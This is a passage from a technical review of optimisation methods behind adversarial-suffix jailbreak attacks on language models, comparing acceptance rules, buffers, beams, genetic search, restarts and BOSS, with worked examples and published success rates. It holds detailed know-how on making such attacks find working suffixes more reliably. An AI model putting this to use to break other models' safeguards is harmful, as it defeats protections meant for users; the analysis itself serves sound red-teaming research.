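Here $\Delta_b$ is the distance from the best candidate in the batch, not from the current suffix. Subtracting the minimum doesn't affect the result, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. If all candidates are worse than the current suffix, T-GCG still moves to one of them. Its rule is a softened form of GCG's, which picks the batch minimum, and it becomes GCG's rule as $T_2$ approaches zero, so cooling never removes loss regression. A Metropolis search, by contrast, becomes elitist as it cools.

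The formula and the Metropolis rule share an origin. If the batch were the entire search space, a Metropolis search with symmetric proposals would, in the long run, visit each candidate with the frequency the formula gives. T-GCG draws from that distribution once per step, using a new batch each time.

Sampling from a whole batch leads to crowding. Suppose the best of 100 candidates has a loss of 0.95 and the other 99 have a loss of 1.00. At $T_2 = 0.01$, each of the others has a weight of $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, compared with 1 for the best. Together they weigh 0.67, so the search picks the best only $1/1.67 = 60\%$ of the time. In general, if all the others are worse by $\delta$,

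$$P(\text{best}) = \frac{1}{1+(B-1)\,e^{-\delta/T_2}}$$

The chance in the example falls to 23% with 512 candidates, and to 11% with 100 candidates and twice the temperature. At the original temperature, a Metropolis test would accept a move from a loss of 0.95 to any given suffix with a loss of 1.00 with a probability of only 0.7%, but T-GCG has 99 such suffixes to choose from.

The next table compares the rules on two batches, with the current suffix at a loss of 0.98 and a temperature of 0.01. The first batch is the one above. In the second, every candidate's loss is 0.08 higher, so the best candidate has a loss of 1.03 and none improves on the current suffix.

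| Rule | Chance that the loss rises, first batch | Chance that the loss rises, second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-minimum | 0% | 100% |
| Elitist | 0% | 0% |
| Metropolis test on the batch winner | 0% | 0.7% |
| T-GCG's sampling | 40% | 100% |

T-GCG therefore regresses whenever GCG would on the same batch, and it sometimes regresses even when the batch contains an improvement. If the batch includes a copy of the current suffix, GCG cannot regress, but T-GCG still can because it may select a worse candidate instead.

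The example is harsh because crowding is strongest when many candidates have nearly the same loss, and here all the inferior candidates are equally close to the best. If the losses in a batch of 100 followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest loss would usually be well below the others, and T-GCG would pick the best candidate about 90% of the time at $T_2=0.01$.

Tan and colleagues set $T_2 = \alpha\mathcal{L}$, so the temperature follows the current loss instead of a fixed schedule. A candidate whose loss exceeds the best candidate's by 1% of the current loss has 14% of the best candidate's weight with $\alpha=0.005$ and 37% with $\alpha=0.01$. Dividing the loss by target length doesn't change these weights, which is an advantage over a fixed temperature. A regression also raises the temperature. If the loss rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the temperature rises by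 half, and the next draw is more likely to miss the best candidate. The current loss can therefore affect the choice through the temperature, but T-GCG never compares it with the candidates' losses.

### What the T-GCG experiments found

Tan and colleagues first ran ordinary GCG on Qwen2.5-0.5B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS-20B, using harmful requests from AdvBench and requests for harmful code. They tested T-GCG only on LLaMA-3.2-1B with AdvBench and call the results preliminary. They used batches of 100 candidates, 200 steps and ten random seeds. Standard deviations are in brackets.

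| Search | ASR by refusal phrases | ASR by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.7% (5.1) | 39.9% (3.2) |
| T-GCG, $\alpha=0.005$ | 73.6% (4.8) | 37.8% (5.3) |
| T-GCG, $\alpha=0.01$ | 66.9% (3.6) | 31.8% (3.8) |

If the standard deviations describe the spread over the ten seeds, the 4.9-point gain measured by refusal phrases has a standard error of about 2.2. This evidence is borderline, and it is weaker still because the gain comes from the better of two temperatures. When GPT-4o is the judge, the same setting scores 2.1 points below GCG, with a standard error of 2.0. The clearest difference in the table is that the higher temperature lowers the GPT-4o-judged score by 8.1 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Tan and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration dilutes the optimization signal, and crowding is a plausible mechanism. In the example with 99 close rivals, doubling $\alpha$ at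 a loss of 2.0 cuts the best candidate's chance of being chosen from 60% to 11%.

The small batches also made this an unfavourable test for extra randomness. Tan and colleagues chose them to save computation and relied on T-GCG's exploration to compensate. But with 100 candidates, plain GCG already moves to a worse suffix at 37% of steps if each candidate has a 1% chance of being no worse than the current one, and at 90% of steps if that chance is 0.1%. It therefore already had many opportunities to leave a local optimum, and rejecting some of these worse candidates might have helped more than accepting additional ones.

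The comparison is also harder to interpret because the algorithm's pseudocode returns the last suffix, and a search at a higher temperature is more likely to end with a loss above the lowest it reached. Returning the suffix with the lowest loss would show whether the higher temperature harmed the search or only its final step.

T-GCG also randomizes the proposal rule. Instead of using GCG's top-256 list for each position, it draws 256 tokens from the vocabulary with probabilities proportional to $e^{-g/T_1}$, where $g$ is the token's gradient and $T_1$ is a second temperature. $T_1$ follows a real cooling schedule, starting at 0.01 and falling by 4% per step to about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ after 200 steps. The pseudocode doesn't make clear whether the same token can be drawn more than once. If it can't, the list gradually turns into GCG's top 256. If it can, the list shrinks towards the single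 top token, which would leave about 20 different swaps for the whole suffix late in the run. Without runs that change one temperature at a time, we can't attribute either the gain or the loss in the table to the acceptance rule alone.

### Temperature in the proposals only

*TAO-Attack* uses a temperature to choose candidates but not to accept them. At each position, it keeps the tokens whose direction best matches the negative gradient, then samples among them with probabilities proportional to $e^{S/\gamma}$, where $S$ is the predicted drop in loss and $\gamma$ is the temperature. The pseudocode then evaluates the batch exactly and moves to the candidate with the lowest loss, although one passage in the text seems to put the sampled token straight into the next suffix.

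Temperature in the proposals randomizes choices based on gradient estimates, before the real losses are known, so a bad draw wastes one evaluation. T-GCG's acceptance rule instead applies temperature to exact losses, and a bad draw replaces the current candidate with a worse one. An elitist search never regresses, however random its proposals are.

*TAO-Attack* includes a bound on what the sampling gives up. With $k$ tokens on the list, the average predicted drop is at least

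$$S_{\max} - \gamma \log k$$

For the paper's values of $\gamma=0.5$ and $k=256$, the second term is about 2.8, so the average predicted drop can be up to that much smaller than the largest one. The bound covers only the estimated effect of one sampled token, so it does not limit how far the exactly evaluated loss can rise. The temperature stays constant during the run, so "annealed" describes these proposals only loosely.

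An ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat isolates the effect of the sampling better than any T-GCG experiment. Plain GCG reached an ASR of 55% in an average of 702 iterations. Adding temperature-based sampling made no visible difference, with an ASR of 55% in an average of 687 iterations. Filtering by direction as well raised the ASR to 65% and lowered the average to 620 iterations. All the ASRs in this ablation are multiples of five points, which would be consistent with a test on 20 requests, so the ten-point gain may amount to only two requests.

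*TAO-Attack*'s proposals slightly raise the risk of regression because they exclude the token already at each position. A batch therefore never contains an accidental copy of the current suffix, which sometimes protects GCG from regressing.

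## Keeping several suffixes in buffers and beams

GCG evaluates 512 candidates at each step and keeps only one. Elitist and annealed searches also keep only one suffix. A search that stores several could return to a promising alternative when its current suffix stops improving, but whether it does depends on how it uses the stored suffixes.

### When a buffer is just an elitist rule

A buffer is a stored list of good suffixes. The search picks one to expand, generating and evaluating a batch of candidates from that suffix. Three choices define a buffer: which candidates enter it, which suffix it evicts when full, and which suffix the search expands next.

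Suppose a search always expands the lowest-loss suffix in its buffer and leaves it there afterwards, and a new candidate enters a full buffer only by replacing the worst suffix. On a fixed, noiseless loss, this is equivalent to the elitist rule, whatever the buffer's size. The best suffix seen so far can leave the buffer only if a better one replaces it, so the search always expands the best suffix seen so far, as an elitist search does. Given the same start, random draws and treatment of ties, the two searches make identical moves. Lower-ranked suffixes take up memory without producing candidates.

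If the search instead removes each suffix from the buffer after expanding it, the method is best-first search, which always expands the most promising suffix not yet expanded. When a batch brings no improvement, the search moves to the best suffix left in the buffer, which usually has a higher loss. The current loss can therefore rise, and the buffer's size affects which suffixes the search can move to.

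### Six suffixes in a chain

This example uses six invented suffixes in the chain E–D–B–A–C–F, where neighbours differ by one swap. Their losses, in that order, are 1.1, 0.8, 0.6, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3. Both searches below start at A and evaluate every neighbour of the suffix they expand. Their buffers can hold all six suffixes, and neither search re-adds a suffix after removing it.

| Expansion | Best suffix stays in the buffer | Best suffix leaves after expansion |
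|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (1.0) | A (1.0) |
| 2 | B (0.6) | B (0.6) |
| 3 | B (0.6) | D (0.8) |
| 4 | B (0.6) | C (0.9) |
| 5 | B (0.6) | F (0.3) |

The elitist buffer holds C from the first expansion on. C is one swap away from the best suffix in the chain, but the search never expands C because B always has a lower loss. Best-first search regresses twice, at D and C, and then reaches F. Under GCG's batch-minimum rule, the search would go from A to B and then alternate between D and B forever.

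Shrinking the elitist buffer to one place changes nothing. Best-first search with one place has no room for C, so it goes from A to B, D and E and then runs out of suffixes. At this size it behaves like GCG with a record of visited suffixes, as in the original Faster-GCG. With two places, it reaches F.

Real batches are random samples, which makes best-first search riskier than it looks here. A batch can miss every improving swap by chance, and best-first search would then discard a suffix that could still be improved. An elitist search would keep trying that suffix, but it gets stuck if no swap improves it, whereas best-first search moves on at once. A compromise would be to remove a suffix only after several batches without an improvement.

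### The buffer in nanoGCG

nanoGCG's buffer is optional and off by default. PandaGuard's source code reproduces the class that implements it. At each step, only the batch winner can enter, and only if its loss is lower than the worst one stored. The program then expands the stored suffix with the lowest loss and never removes it for having been expanded. Any buffer size from one upwards therefore gives the strict elitist rule. Even ties don't matter, because sorting leaves the older of two equally good suffixes in front.

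A larger buffer affects only the start of the run. The program fills the extra places with random strings of punctuation and letters, evaluates them along with the configured starting suffix, and begins from the best. A run with a buffer of 16 is thus an elitist search from the best of 16 strings. If the starting losses were normally distributed, the best of 16 would be about 1.8 standard deviations below the average. That advantage probably shrinks quickly, since many swaps lower the loss early in a run.

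The missing experiment on the elitist rule is a comparison of buffer sizes zero and one, which use the same starting suffix and proposal rule. Using size 16 would also change how the starting suffix is chosen, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the acceptance rule. Gray Swan AI's documentation gives no results for different buffer sizes.

With the buffer on, PandaGuard's program logs the loss of each batch winner next to the best stored suffix, even though that loss may belong to a different suffix. If the current suffix has a loss of 0.60 and the next batch winner has 0.75, the program logs 0.75 but keeps the suffix with 0.60. The logged losses can therefore rise and fall even in a run that never regresses. For this comparison, the correct trace is the running minimum of the losses, including the starting loss.

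The program returns the suffix logged next to the lowest batch loss. With the buffer on, this is the starting suffix if no batch produced a lower loss than it did. With the buffer off, the program can return the starting suffix only if the search comes back to it.

### The query-based attack

Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, used a buffer to attack models they could reach only through an API. Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), generates random single-token swaps, screens them with a local proxy model, and sends only the most promising to the target model. In their main experiment, the proxy screened 8,192 candidates per step, the target model evaluated 32, and the buffer held 128 suffixes.

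The text and the pseudocode describe GCQ's buffer differently. According to the text, it holds the "best unexplored nodes", which would make GCQ a best-first search. The pseudocode builds every batch from the lowest-loss suffix in the buffer and never removes that suffix after expanding it, so GCQ as printed is elitist. Another passage in the text matches the pseudocode, describing each update as starting from the best string found so far. The two versions make the same moves until a batch contains no improvement.

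Hayase and colleagues introduced the buffer mainly to save money. Through the API, they had to compute the loss one target token at a time, and each token can only add to the total. Once the partial sum exceeds the worst stored loss, the candidate cannot enter the buffer, so they can skip the remaining queries for it. For example, if the first token of the target "The sky is" contributes 0.92 to the loss and the worst stored loss is 0.80, one token is enough to reject the candidate. Stopping early reduced the total cost of the attack by about 30%.

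A large buffer is an odd choice for that purpose if the pseudocode is right. With a buffer of one, the cut-off would be the best loss seen so far instead of the 128th best, so the program could stop sooner and still follow the same path from the same start. The other 127 places would be useful only if GCQ expanded some of them, as a best-first search does.

Hayase and colleagues report no runs with other buffer sizes, so the effect of the size on success is unknown. They do show that the starting prompt and the proxy model mattered a great deal. On GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, GCQ produced 86.0% of 574 target strings for at most 20 cents each. A starting prompt designed to favour the target accounted for 28% of the strings before any search. When they reran the first 20 strings from random starts, only two succeeded. Against the 7B version of Vicuna 1.3, with the same acceptance rule, the success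 rate was 79.1% when that model served as its own proxy and 38.8% when the 13B version was the proxy.

OpenAI changed its API in March 2024, which made the loss much more expensive to compute this way. Hayase and colleagues also tested a version without a proxy on Vicuna 7B. It tries one random replacement at every position, picks the position where the loss fell most, and tries more tokens there. With gradients, this took about half as many loss evaluations as GCG to reach the same success rate. With purely random tokens, it still outperformed GCG by about 30%. They attribute the savings to how the attack chooses positions. However, they describe the random version as checking whether each replacement has made progress, which sounds like an elitist test. If so, the attack differs from GCG in its acceptance rule as well as its proposals, and some of the gain may come from rejecting replacements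 that raise the loss.

### Noise in stored losses

API losses are noisy. When Hayase and colleagues evaluated one prompt 1,000 times, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.068. They did not correct for this because the best and worst losses in the buffer usually differed by at least 3. That gap is relevant to whether a candidate enters the buffer, but the choice of which suffix to expand depends on differences among the best suffixes, which can be much smaller. If all 32 candidates in a batch were equally good, the lowest reading would be about 0.14 below the true loss on average. A search with an elitist buffer would keep expanding the suffix with that reading until another candidate got a lower one.

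The lower-ranked suffixes in an elitist buffer could be useful if the search rescored them. If the top suffix got a higher loss when re-evaluated, the next one could replace it. A universal attack could also rescore the whole buffer whenever it added a training request, because a different stored suffix might be best on the new objective. GCQ and PandaGuard's program do neither, and keep the loss from each suffix's first evaluation.

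Noise also affects success itself. Hayase and colleagues tested each solution once more, and about 90% produced the target again.

### Haize Labs' ACG

Gray Swan AI credits the idea for nanoGCG's buffer to Hayase and colleagues and to the Accelerated Coordinate Gradient (ACG) attack. Haize Labs, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses, presented ACG in a March 2024 post titled *Making a SOTA Adversarial Attack on LLMs 38x Faster*. The shared credit suggests but doesn't establish that ACG also expands its best stored suffix. Gray Swan AI also credits ACG for multi-token swaps, so the speedup in the title reflects more than one change and doesn't measure the effect of the buffer alone.

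### Beam search

A beam is a set of suffixes that the search expands together. In each round, a beam search of width $K$ generates candidates from all $K$ suffixes and keeps the $K$ with the lowest losses. Every stored suffix therefore contributes to the search, unlike the lower-ranked suffixes in nanoGCG's buffer. With $K=1$, this is the batch-minimum rule.

A beam has several current suffixes, so regression is defined by the lowest loss among them. Let $b_t$ be that loss after round $t$. Round $t$ regresses if $b_t > b_{t-1}$.

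Like GCG, an ordinary beam can lose its best suffix because it doesn't compare parents with their offspring. In the six-suffix chain, a beam of width two goes from A to B and C, and then to F and D. It now holds the best suffix, but in the third round it returns to B and C, and its lowest loss rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

*BeamAttack* (2023), which fools text classifiers by replacing words, prevents this by letting the previous beam compete with the new candidates. In the chain, it keeps F and B after the second round and never loses F. This is the beam counterpart of plus selection, and with a width of one it is the elitist rule. With a larger width, it prevents regression and also searches from several places at once, while an elitist buffer does not do both.

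When compute is fixed, a wider beam leaves fewer evaluations for each suffix. If a beam of width eight shares 512 evaluations equally, its best suffix gets 64. Suppose one in a thousand of that suffix's candidates is no worse than it, and the other seven suffixes are so much worse that none of their candidates can match it. The lowest loss in an ordinary beam then rises in 94% of rounds, compared with 60% for GCG with the same 512 evaluations. Merging the old beam with the new candidates would remove the regressions, but the best suffix would still improve less often than in GCG.

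Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT), introduced by Wallace and colleagues in 2019, is usually described as a beam search over token replacements. At each position, from left to right, it combines every suffix in the beam with the replacement tokens that the gradient ranks highest, and keeps the combinations with the lowest exact losses. All the suffixes have the same length, so the definition of regression for beams applies directly. If the candidates include the current token, the lowest loss cannot rise on fixed data.

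Implementations called UAT can use different algorithms, as can those called GCG. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the test requests of that name, describes its adapted UAT as updating each token once using the gradient's estimate, and does not mention a beam.

### Building a suffix from left to right

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token instead of editing a complete one. It starts with $k_1$ one-token suffixes sampled from the target model's next-token predictions. In each round, it samples $k_2$ next tokens for every suffix in the beam, evaluates all $k_1 k_2$ extensions, and keeps the best $k_1$. BEAST needs no gradients, and Cardoso and colleagues point out that the forward pass that scores a candidate also provides the predictions for its next token. Sampling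 likely tokens keeps the suffix fairly readable but leaves most of the vocabulary untried.

BEAST adds a token at each step, so its successive losses belong to suffixes of different lengths. Suppose the lowest loss is 0.60 with four tokens and 0.70 with five. The search had to add a fifth token, and none of those it tried lowered the loss. It did not replace a good suffix with a worse one of the same length. The four earlier tokens are still there, and a sixth may bring the loss below 0.60.

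What BEAST can lose for good is a suffix that it drops from the beam. Let $V(s)$ be the lowest loss that any completion of the partial suffix $s$ to the full length can reach. The search makes a pruning error if

$$\min_{s\,\in\,\text{dropped}} V(s) < \min_{s\,\in\,\text{kept}} V(s)$$

This means the best possible ending now starts from a suffix the search has discarded. GCG can return to a suffix it has left, but BEAST never edits earlier tokens, so it cannot undo a pruning error within the same run. There are too many completions to compute $V$ exactly for a real model, but a researcher could estimate how often such errors occur by completing a sample of the discarded suffixes and comparing their final losses with those of the kept ones.

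BEAST stores the lowest-loss suffix of any length from two tokens up and returns that one, which protects it from a rise in loss near the end. *Claudini* requires suffixes of a fixed length, so its version returns the best full-length suffix from several independent beam searches, even if a shorter one had a lower loss. This restriction could have contributed to BEAST's poor results in that benchmark, though the narrow choice of tokens seems a more likely cause.

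### Wider beams

A wider beam usually helps, but it can make the result worse. Suppose a left-to-right search has two one-token suffixes, P with a loss of 1.0 and Q with a loss of 1.1. P's best extension has a loss of 0.9 and leads to a three-token suffix with a loss of 0.2. Q has two extensions, with losses of 0.7 and 0.8, but the best three-token suffix they lead to has a loss of 0.6. A beam of width one drops Q and reaches 0.2. A beam of width two keeps both P and Q, then keeps only Q's two extensions and ends at 0.6. A beam of width three also keeps P's extension and reaches 0.2 again.

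Small pruning risks add up over a run. If the start of the best suffix has a 95% chance of surviving each round, independently of the other rounds, it has only a 38% chance of surviving all 19 rounds needed to build a 20-token suffix. At 99% per round, the chance is 83%.

BEAST's results improve with a larger beam, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of beam width. On Vicuna-7B, Sadasivan and colleagues report an ASR of 66% after 10 seconds and 98% after 2.65 minutes, measured by checking responses for refusal phrases. They set $k_1 = k_2$, so widening the beam also meant trying more tokens for each suffix. Doubling both numbers quadruples the evaluations per round. The gain could come from fewer pruning errors, better proposals or more compute.

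*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) varies beam width more cleanly, in attacks that replace words to fool a text classifier. The results below compare greedy search with a beam of width eight for three sources of replacement words.

| Source of replacements | Greedy: success rate | Width 8: success rate | Greedy: queries | Width 8: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word embeddings | 20.6% | 21.8% | 35 | 175 |
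| HowNet | 78.6% | 81.2% | 214 | 632 |
| WordNet | 59.4% | 65.8% | 69 | 303 |

The wider beam raised the success rate by 1.2 to 6.4 points and used three to five times as many queries. The source of the replacement words made a much larger difference than the beam. The study also found that the best search method depended on the query budget and the model under attack. These attacks choose among a limited set of substitutes for each word, so the size of the gain may not carry over to suffixes built from any token in the vocabulary.

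A wider beam helps less when its suffixes lack diversity. Suffixes made from the same parent by single-token swaps differ at no more than two positions and often have similar losses. One good parent can therefore fill the beam with near-copies, all close to the same local optimum. A best-first buffer has the same weakness, because a single batch of 512 candidates could fill all 128 places in a buffer the size of GCQ's.

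This happens even when no suffix is much more likely to survive than the others. If every candidate had the same chance of survival, all eight suffixes in a beam of width eight would descend from a single earlier suffix after about 14 rounds on average. Selection by loss usually shortens that time, because parents with lower losses leave more survivors. A search can limit how many survivors share a parent, but it then has to keep some suffixes with higher losses. Suffixes in separate runs don't compete until the search chooses among the results, as Xiao and colleagues do with the end points of several short runs.

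## Populations, restarts and perturbation

Like a beam, a genetic algorithm stores several suffixes, called its population, but it can also combine two of them into a new one. In each generation, the algorithm chooses parents, combines them in pairs, changes some tokens at random, and decides which suffixes go into the next population. As with a beam, a generation regresses if the lowest loss in the population rises.

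### Protecting the best members

Many genetic algorithms copy a fixed number of their best members, the elite, unchanged into the next generation. Offspring fill the other places, whatever their losses. Suppose the three lowest losses in a population of ten are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75, and the elite is the best two members. If all eight offspring have losses above 1.00, the lowest loss stays at 0.60, but the third-lowest rises from 0.75 to over 1.00. These offspring can still become parents, so the search keeps its best suffix while also exploring from suffixes that an elitist rule would reject.

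A stricter method makes one offspring at a time, which replaces the worst member only if it is at least as good. If the losses are exact, the loss at each rank in the population, from best to worst, can never rise. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (Opris and Antipov, 2026) analyses an algorithm of this type.

### Crossover

One-point crossover cuts two parents at the same random position and exchanges the ends. If the parents are $t_1t_2t_3t_4t_5$ and $w_1w_2w_3w_4w_5$ and the cut comes after the third token, the offspring are $t_1t_2t_3w_4w_5$ and $w_1w_2w_3t_4t_5$. Crossover can change many positions at once, but only to tokens the other parent has in those positions, whereas a token swap can change one position to any token in the vocabulary. Identical parents produce only copies of themselves, so crossover has no effect once the population has converged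 on one suffix. Crossover can also produce a worse suffix, because the start of a suffix may work only with its own ending.

Crossover can cross a valley of low scores that mutation would almost never cross. The test function Jump has such a valley around its optimum, the all-ones string. Suppose two 300-bit parents each have three zeros, in different places. Standard mutation has to flip exactly the three zeros of one parent, which happens about once in 73 million tries. Uniform crossover takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, so it only has to take a 1 at each of the six positions where the parents differ. This happens once in $2^6 = 64$ tries, or about once in 174 if a standard mutation follows and has to leave the result unchanged.

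The advantage of crossover depends on the parents being different. Opris and Antipov prove that, with a suitable population size, an algorithm that picks the two most distant parents often enough can solve Jump in expected time $O(k4^k n\log n)$, where $k$ is the width of the valley. Classic algorithms that use only mutation need time of order $n^k$. According to *Escaping Local Optima using Crossover with Emergent or Reinforced Diversity* (2016), crossover followed by mutation can also create this diversity on Jump without any special mechanism. These results use uniform crossover on bit strings. One-point crossover on suffixes would also need the useful tokens to lie on the right sides of the cut.

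### A token-level genetic attack

In *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023) used a genetic algorithm to find universal suffixes for Vicuna-7B and LLaMA2-7B from the models' text output alone. Later work calls the attack LLS. Its populations had 10, 20 or 30 suffixes, a fifth of them elite, and ran for 100 generations. To choose a parent, the algorithm drew two members at random and took the better one. If the two draws are always different, the best member of a population of ten has a 20% chance of being chosen each time, and the worst is never chosen. One-point crossover and random token replacement then produced the offspring.

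LLS has no access to the model's probabilities, so it cannot compute a token-forcing loss. Instead, it uses a separate model that turns text into vectors to score a suffix by how close the model's answers are in meaning to the target opening. It averages each score over 50 training requests and draws new requests every generation. Elite suffixes pass unchanged into the next generation, but they remain elite only if they also score well on the new sample.

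A good suffix can lose its place through bad luck in this draw. Suppose a good suffix and a rival both have scores that vary between requests with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the good suffix's true average is better by 0.02. If each is scored on a separate sample of 50 requests, the rival scores better about 31% of the time. Scoring the whole population on the same 50 requests would remove much of this noise, because a hard request would usually lower both scores. Antipov and Doerr's warning about re-evaluating parents applies here, because the search could discard its best suffix in any generation.

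Lapid and colleagues report average ASRs of 94.0% to 95.5% on Vicuna and 97.8% to 98.7% on LLaMA2, depending on the model that produced the vectors. Without the attack, the rates were 0.6% and 16.3%. They counted an answer as a success if it began with the target phrase and contained none of a short list of refusals. They also instructed the model to begin with that phrase if it knew the answer, which may have helped. Tripling the population tripled the number of queries but did not clearly change ASR, perhaps because there was little room for improvement.

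LLS does less well on harder targets. *Claudini* reports that, with equal compute on random ten-token targets, the average loss was 10.51 for LLS and 4.43 for GCG, although LLS had the lowest loss of the four methods that *Claudini* classes as gradient-free. Anifer, Kembu and colleagues (2026) still use much the same design in *GAS-Leak-LLM*, combining an elite, small tournaments and one-point crossover.

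### Independent restarts

An attacker can also run the whole search several times, independently. If each run succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $q=0.2$, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time, and at least one of ten 89%. But ten runs take ten times as many steps as one, so these figures don't show that restarts are a good use of compute. With a fixed budget, adding runs makes each one shorter, which lowers $q$. If one 500-step run succeeds half the time, ten 50-step runs do better only if each has more than a 6.7% chance of success.

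The formula also assumes the same $q$ for every request, so it is wrong to use a published ASR as $q$. An ASR of 20% could mean that every request has a 20% chance of success, or that a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. Ten runs would break 89% of requests in the first case and 20% in the second. The study of layered safeguards described earlier found a correlation of 0.62 between the requests that different seeds broke. If the requests' chances of success followed a beta distribution with a mean of 50% and produced that correlation, ten runs would break about 75% of requests, while the formula gives 99.9%.

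Restarts help most when some runs get stuck for a very long time. Suppose half of all runs succeed at step 50 and the other half at step 5,000. A single run then takes 2,525 steps on average, but a search that restarts after every 50 steps takes only 100. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that some restart time lowers the average whenever the distribution of running times has a long tail. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) shows that multiplying every running time by the same factor does not change whether restarts help, which depends on the shape of the distribution. Estimating that shape for a suffix attack requires many runs on the same request.

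### Continuing the best runs

Plain restarts give every run the same number of steps, including those that are going badly. Bet-and-run instead makes several short runs and spends the rest of the budget on the best one. Friedrich, Kötzing and Wagner (2016), in *A Generic Bet-and-run Strategy*, compared 14 ways of dividing a fixed amount of time on two classical problems: finding a short round trip through many cities, and finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network.

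One of the best strategies made 40 runs of 1% of the budget each and gave the remaining 60% to the best one. At the largest budget, its average ranks on the two problems were 2.2 and 1.0 out of 14. Four independent runs of 25% ranked 5.1 and 6.9, and a single long run ranked 13.7 and 10.1. Results worsened quickly when the initial runs were too many or too long.

Successive halving makes this decision in stages. In each round, it gives every remaining run the same number of steps and then drops the worse half, until one run is left. Every round has the same total budget. With eight runs and 480 steps, each of the eight gets 20 steps, each of the remaining four gets 40 more, and each of the last two gets 80 more, so the winner runs for 140 steps.

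A run with a high loss early on can still end with the lowest. Suppose run P has a loss of 1.5 after 20 steps and would end at 0.6, while run Q has a loss of 1.7 and would end at 0.2. Halving may drop Q because its loss is higher at that point. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) show that this can't happen if each loss is closer to its final value than half the gap between the two final values. Here each loss would have to be within 0.2 of its final value, but after 20 steps P is still 0.9 away and Q is 1.5 away.

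Under their guarantee, successive halving finds the best run if the budget is large enough for the losses to settle in this way. The guarantee requires each run's loss to approach a limit, which the current loss in GCG need not do, since it can keep rising and falling. The best-seen loss always has a limit because it never rises and cannot fall below zero. Ranking runs by best-seen loss therefore meets the requirement, but does not show how many steps are enough.

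### BOSS: many short runs instead of one long one

Xiao and colleagues applied this kind of budget division to GCG. Their method, BOSS (Breadth-Oriented Suffix Search), starts ten runs of 30 steps from the same suffix, so the runs differ only in their random draws. It then selects four of the resulting suffixes as parents and continues each for 50 steps. The total is 500 steps, the same as the single long run they use as a baseline, but no suffix is optimized for more than 80 steps.

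BOSS uses new criteria to choose which four suffixes to continue and which of the 14 end points to return. A suffix is eligible if it brings nearly as many training requests below a loss threshold as the best suffix in the set. BOSS ranks the eligible suffixes by a weighted sum of two rescaled losses, the average over all training requests and the average over the hardest half, with more than twice as much weight on the first. It adds these criteria because an attack can lower its average loss by reducing the loss on requests that already work.

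Xiao and colleagues optimized each suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200, with three seeds and HarmBench's judge model. They also tested two partial versions, each applying the new criteria to only one of the choices and average loss to the other. Both kept the ten short runs and four continuations. The table gives ASRs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model used for optimization. MC-GCG, which Xiao and colleagues call I-GCG, is a variant by Jia and colleagues that changes several tokens at once. GJO is a variant that relaxes what the target requires of the answer.

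| Base attack | One long run | New criteria for parents only | New criteria for final suffix only | New criteria for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
| MC-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% |

### Choosing a suffix and finding one

The "parents only" and "both" versions differ only in how they choose the final suffix. They select parents in the same way, so apart from random variation they generate the same kind of pool of 14 suffixes. With GCG, returning the suffix with the lowest average loss gives 55.0%, and choosing by the new criteria gives 78.7%. The difference of 23.7 points (standard error about 2.3) did not require a better search, because the better suffixes were already in the pool. The effect was similar in RAILS, where about 35 points came from selection after the search had ended.

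Comparing "final suffix only" with "both" isolates the choice of parents, which affects what the search finds. For GCG, the choice of parents adds 13.5 points, less than the final choice adds. The final choice also adds more for MC-GCG (15.0 points, against 9.8 from the parents), but it adds less for GJO (5.9 against 19.9). Choosing well among finished suffixes can therefore matter more than finding better ones, depending on the attack.

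When the suffixes are tested on seven other models, the final choice adds 12 to 15 points to the average ASR across the three attacks, while the choice of parents adds 3 to 8. These averages are recalculated from the rates for individual models, because the averages printed in the paper do not match those rates. For GJO with the new criteria used only to choose parents, the paper gives an average of 64.1%, but its seven rates average 58.7%.

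None of these comparisons isolates the effect of breadth, which would require a fifth version with the same short runs and continuations but average loss for both choices. If the effects of the two choices were additive, this version of GCG would score $55.0 + 65.2 - 78.7 = 41.5\%$, slightly below the single long run. The same calculation gives 42.0% for MC-GCG, 12 points above its baseline, and 56.9% for GJO, 7 points below its baseline. The effects may well not be additive, so these figures only show that the published results are compatible with breadth alone contributing nothing to GCG.

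Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of initial runs with the total fixed at 500 steps. Several runs generally transferred better than one, and results often peaked at around ten. But more runs give more end points to choose from, so this experiment changes both the search and the choice of suffix. A fairer baseline would save 14 suffixes at intervals along the long run and choose among them with the new criteria. If that baseline came close to 78.7%, most of the gain would come from the choice of suffix.

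BOSS leaves the acceptance rule unchanged. Every run uses the batch-minimum rule and passes on its last suffix. Short runs may still avoid much of the regression in a long one, because good swaps are still common early on. Suppose the share of swaps that don't raise the loss falls from 5% to 0.05% over a 500-step run, as in the earlier example. With the batches of 128 that Xiao and colleagues used, the long run would regress on about 240 of its steps, and the ten short runs and four continuations would regress on about six steps in total. No one has published loss traces that would test this prediction, and a low regression rate would not by itself make an 80-step suffix better than a 500-step one.

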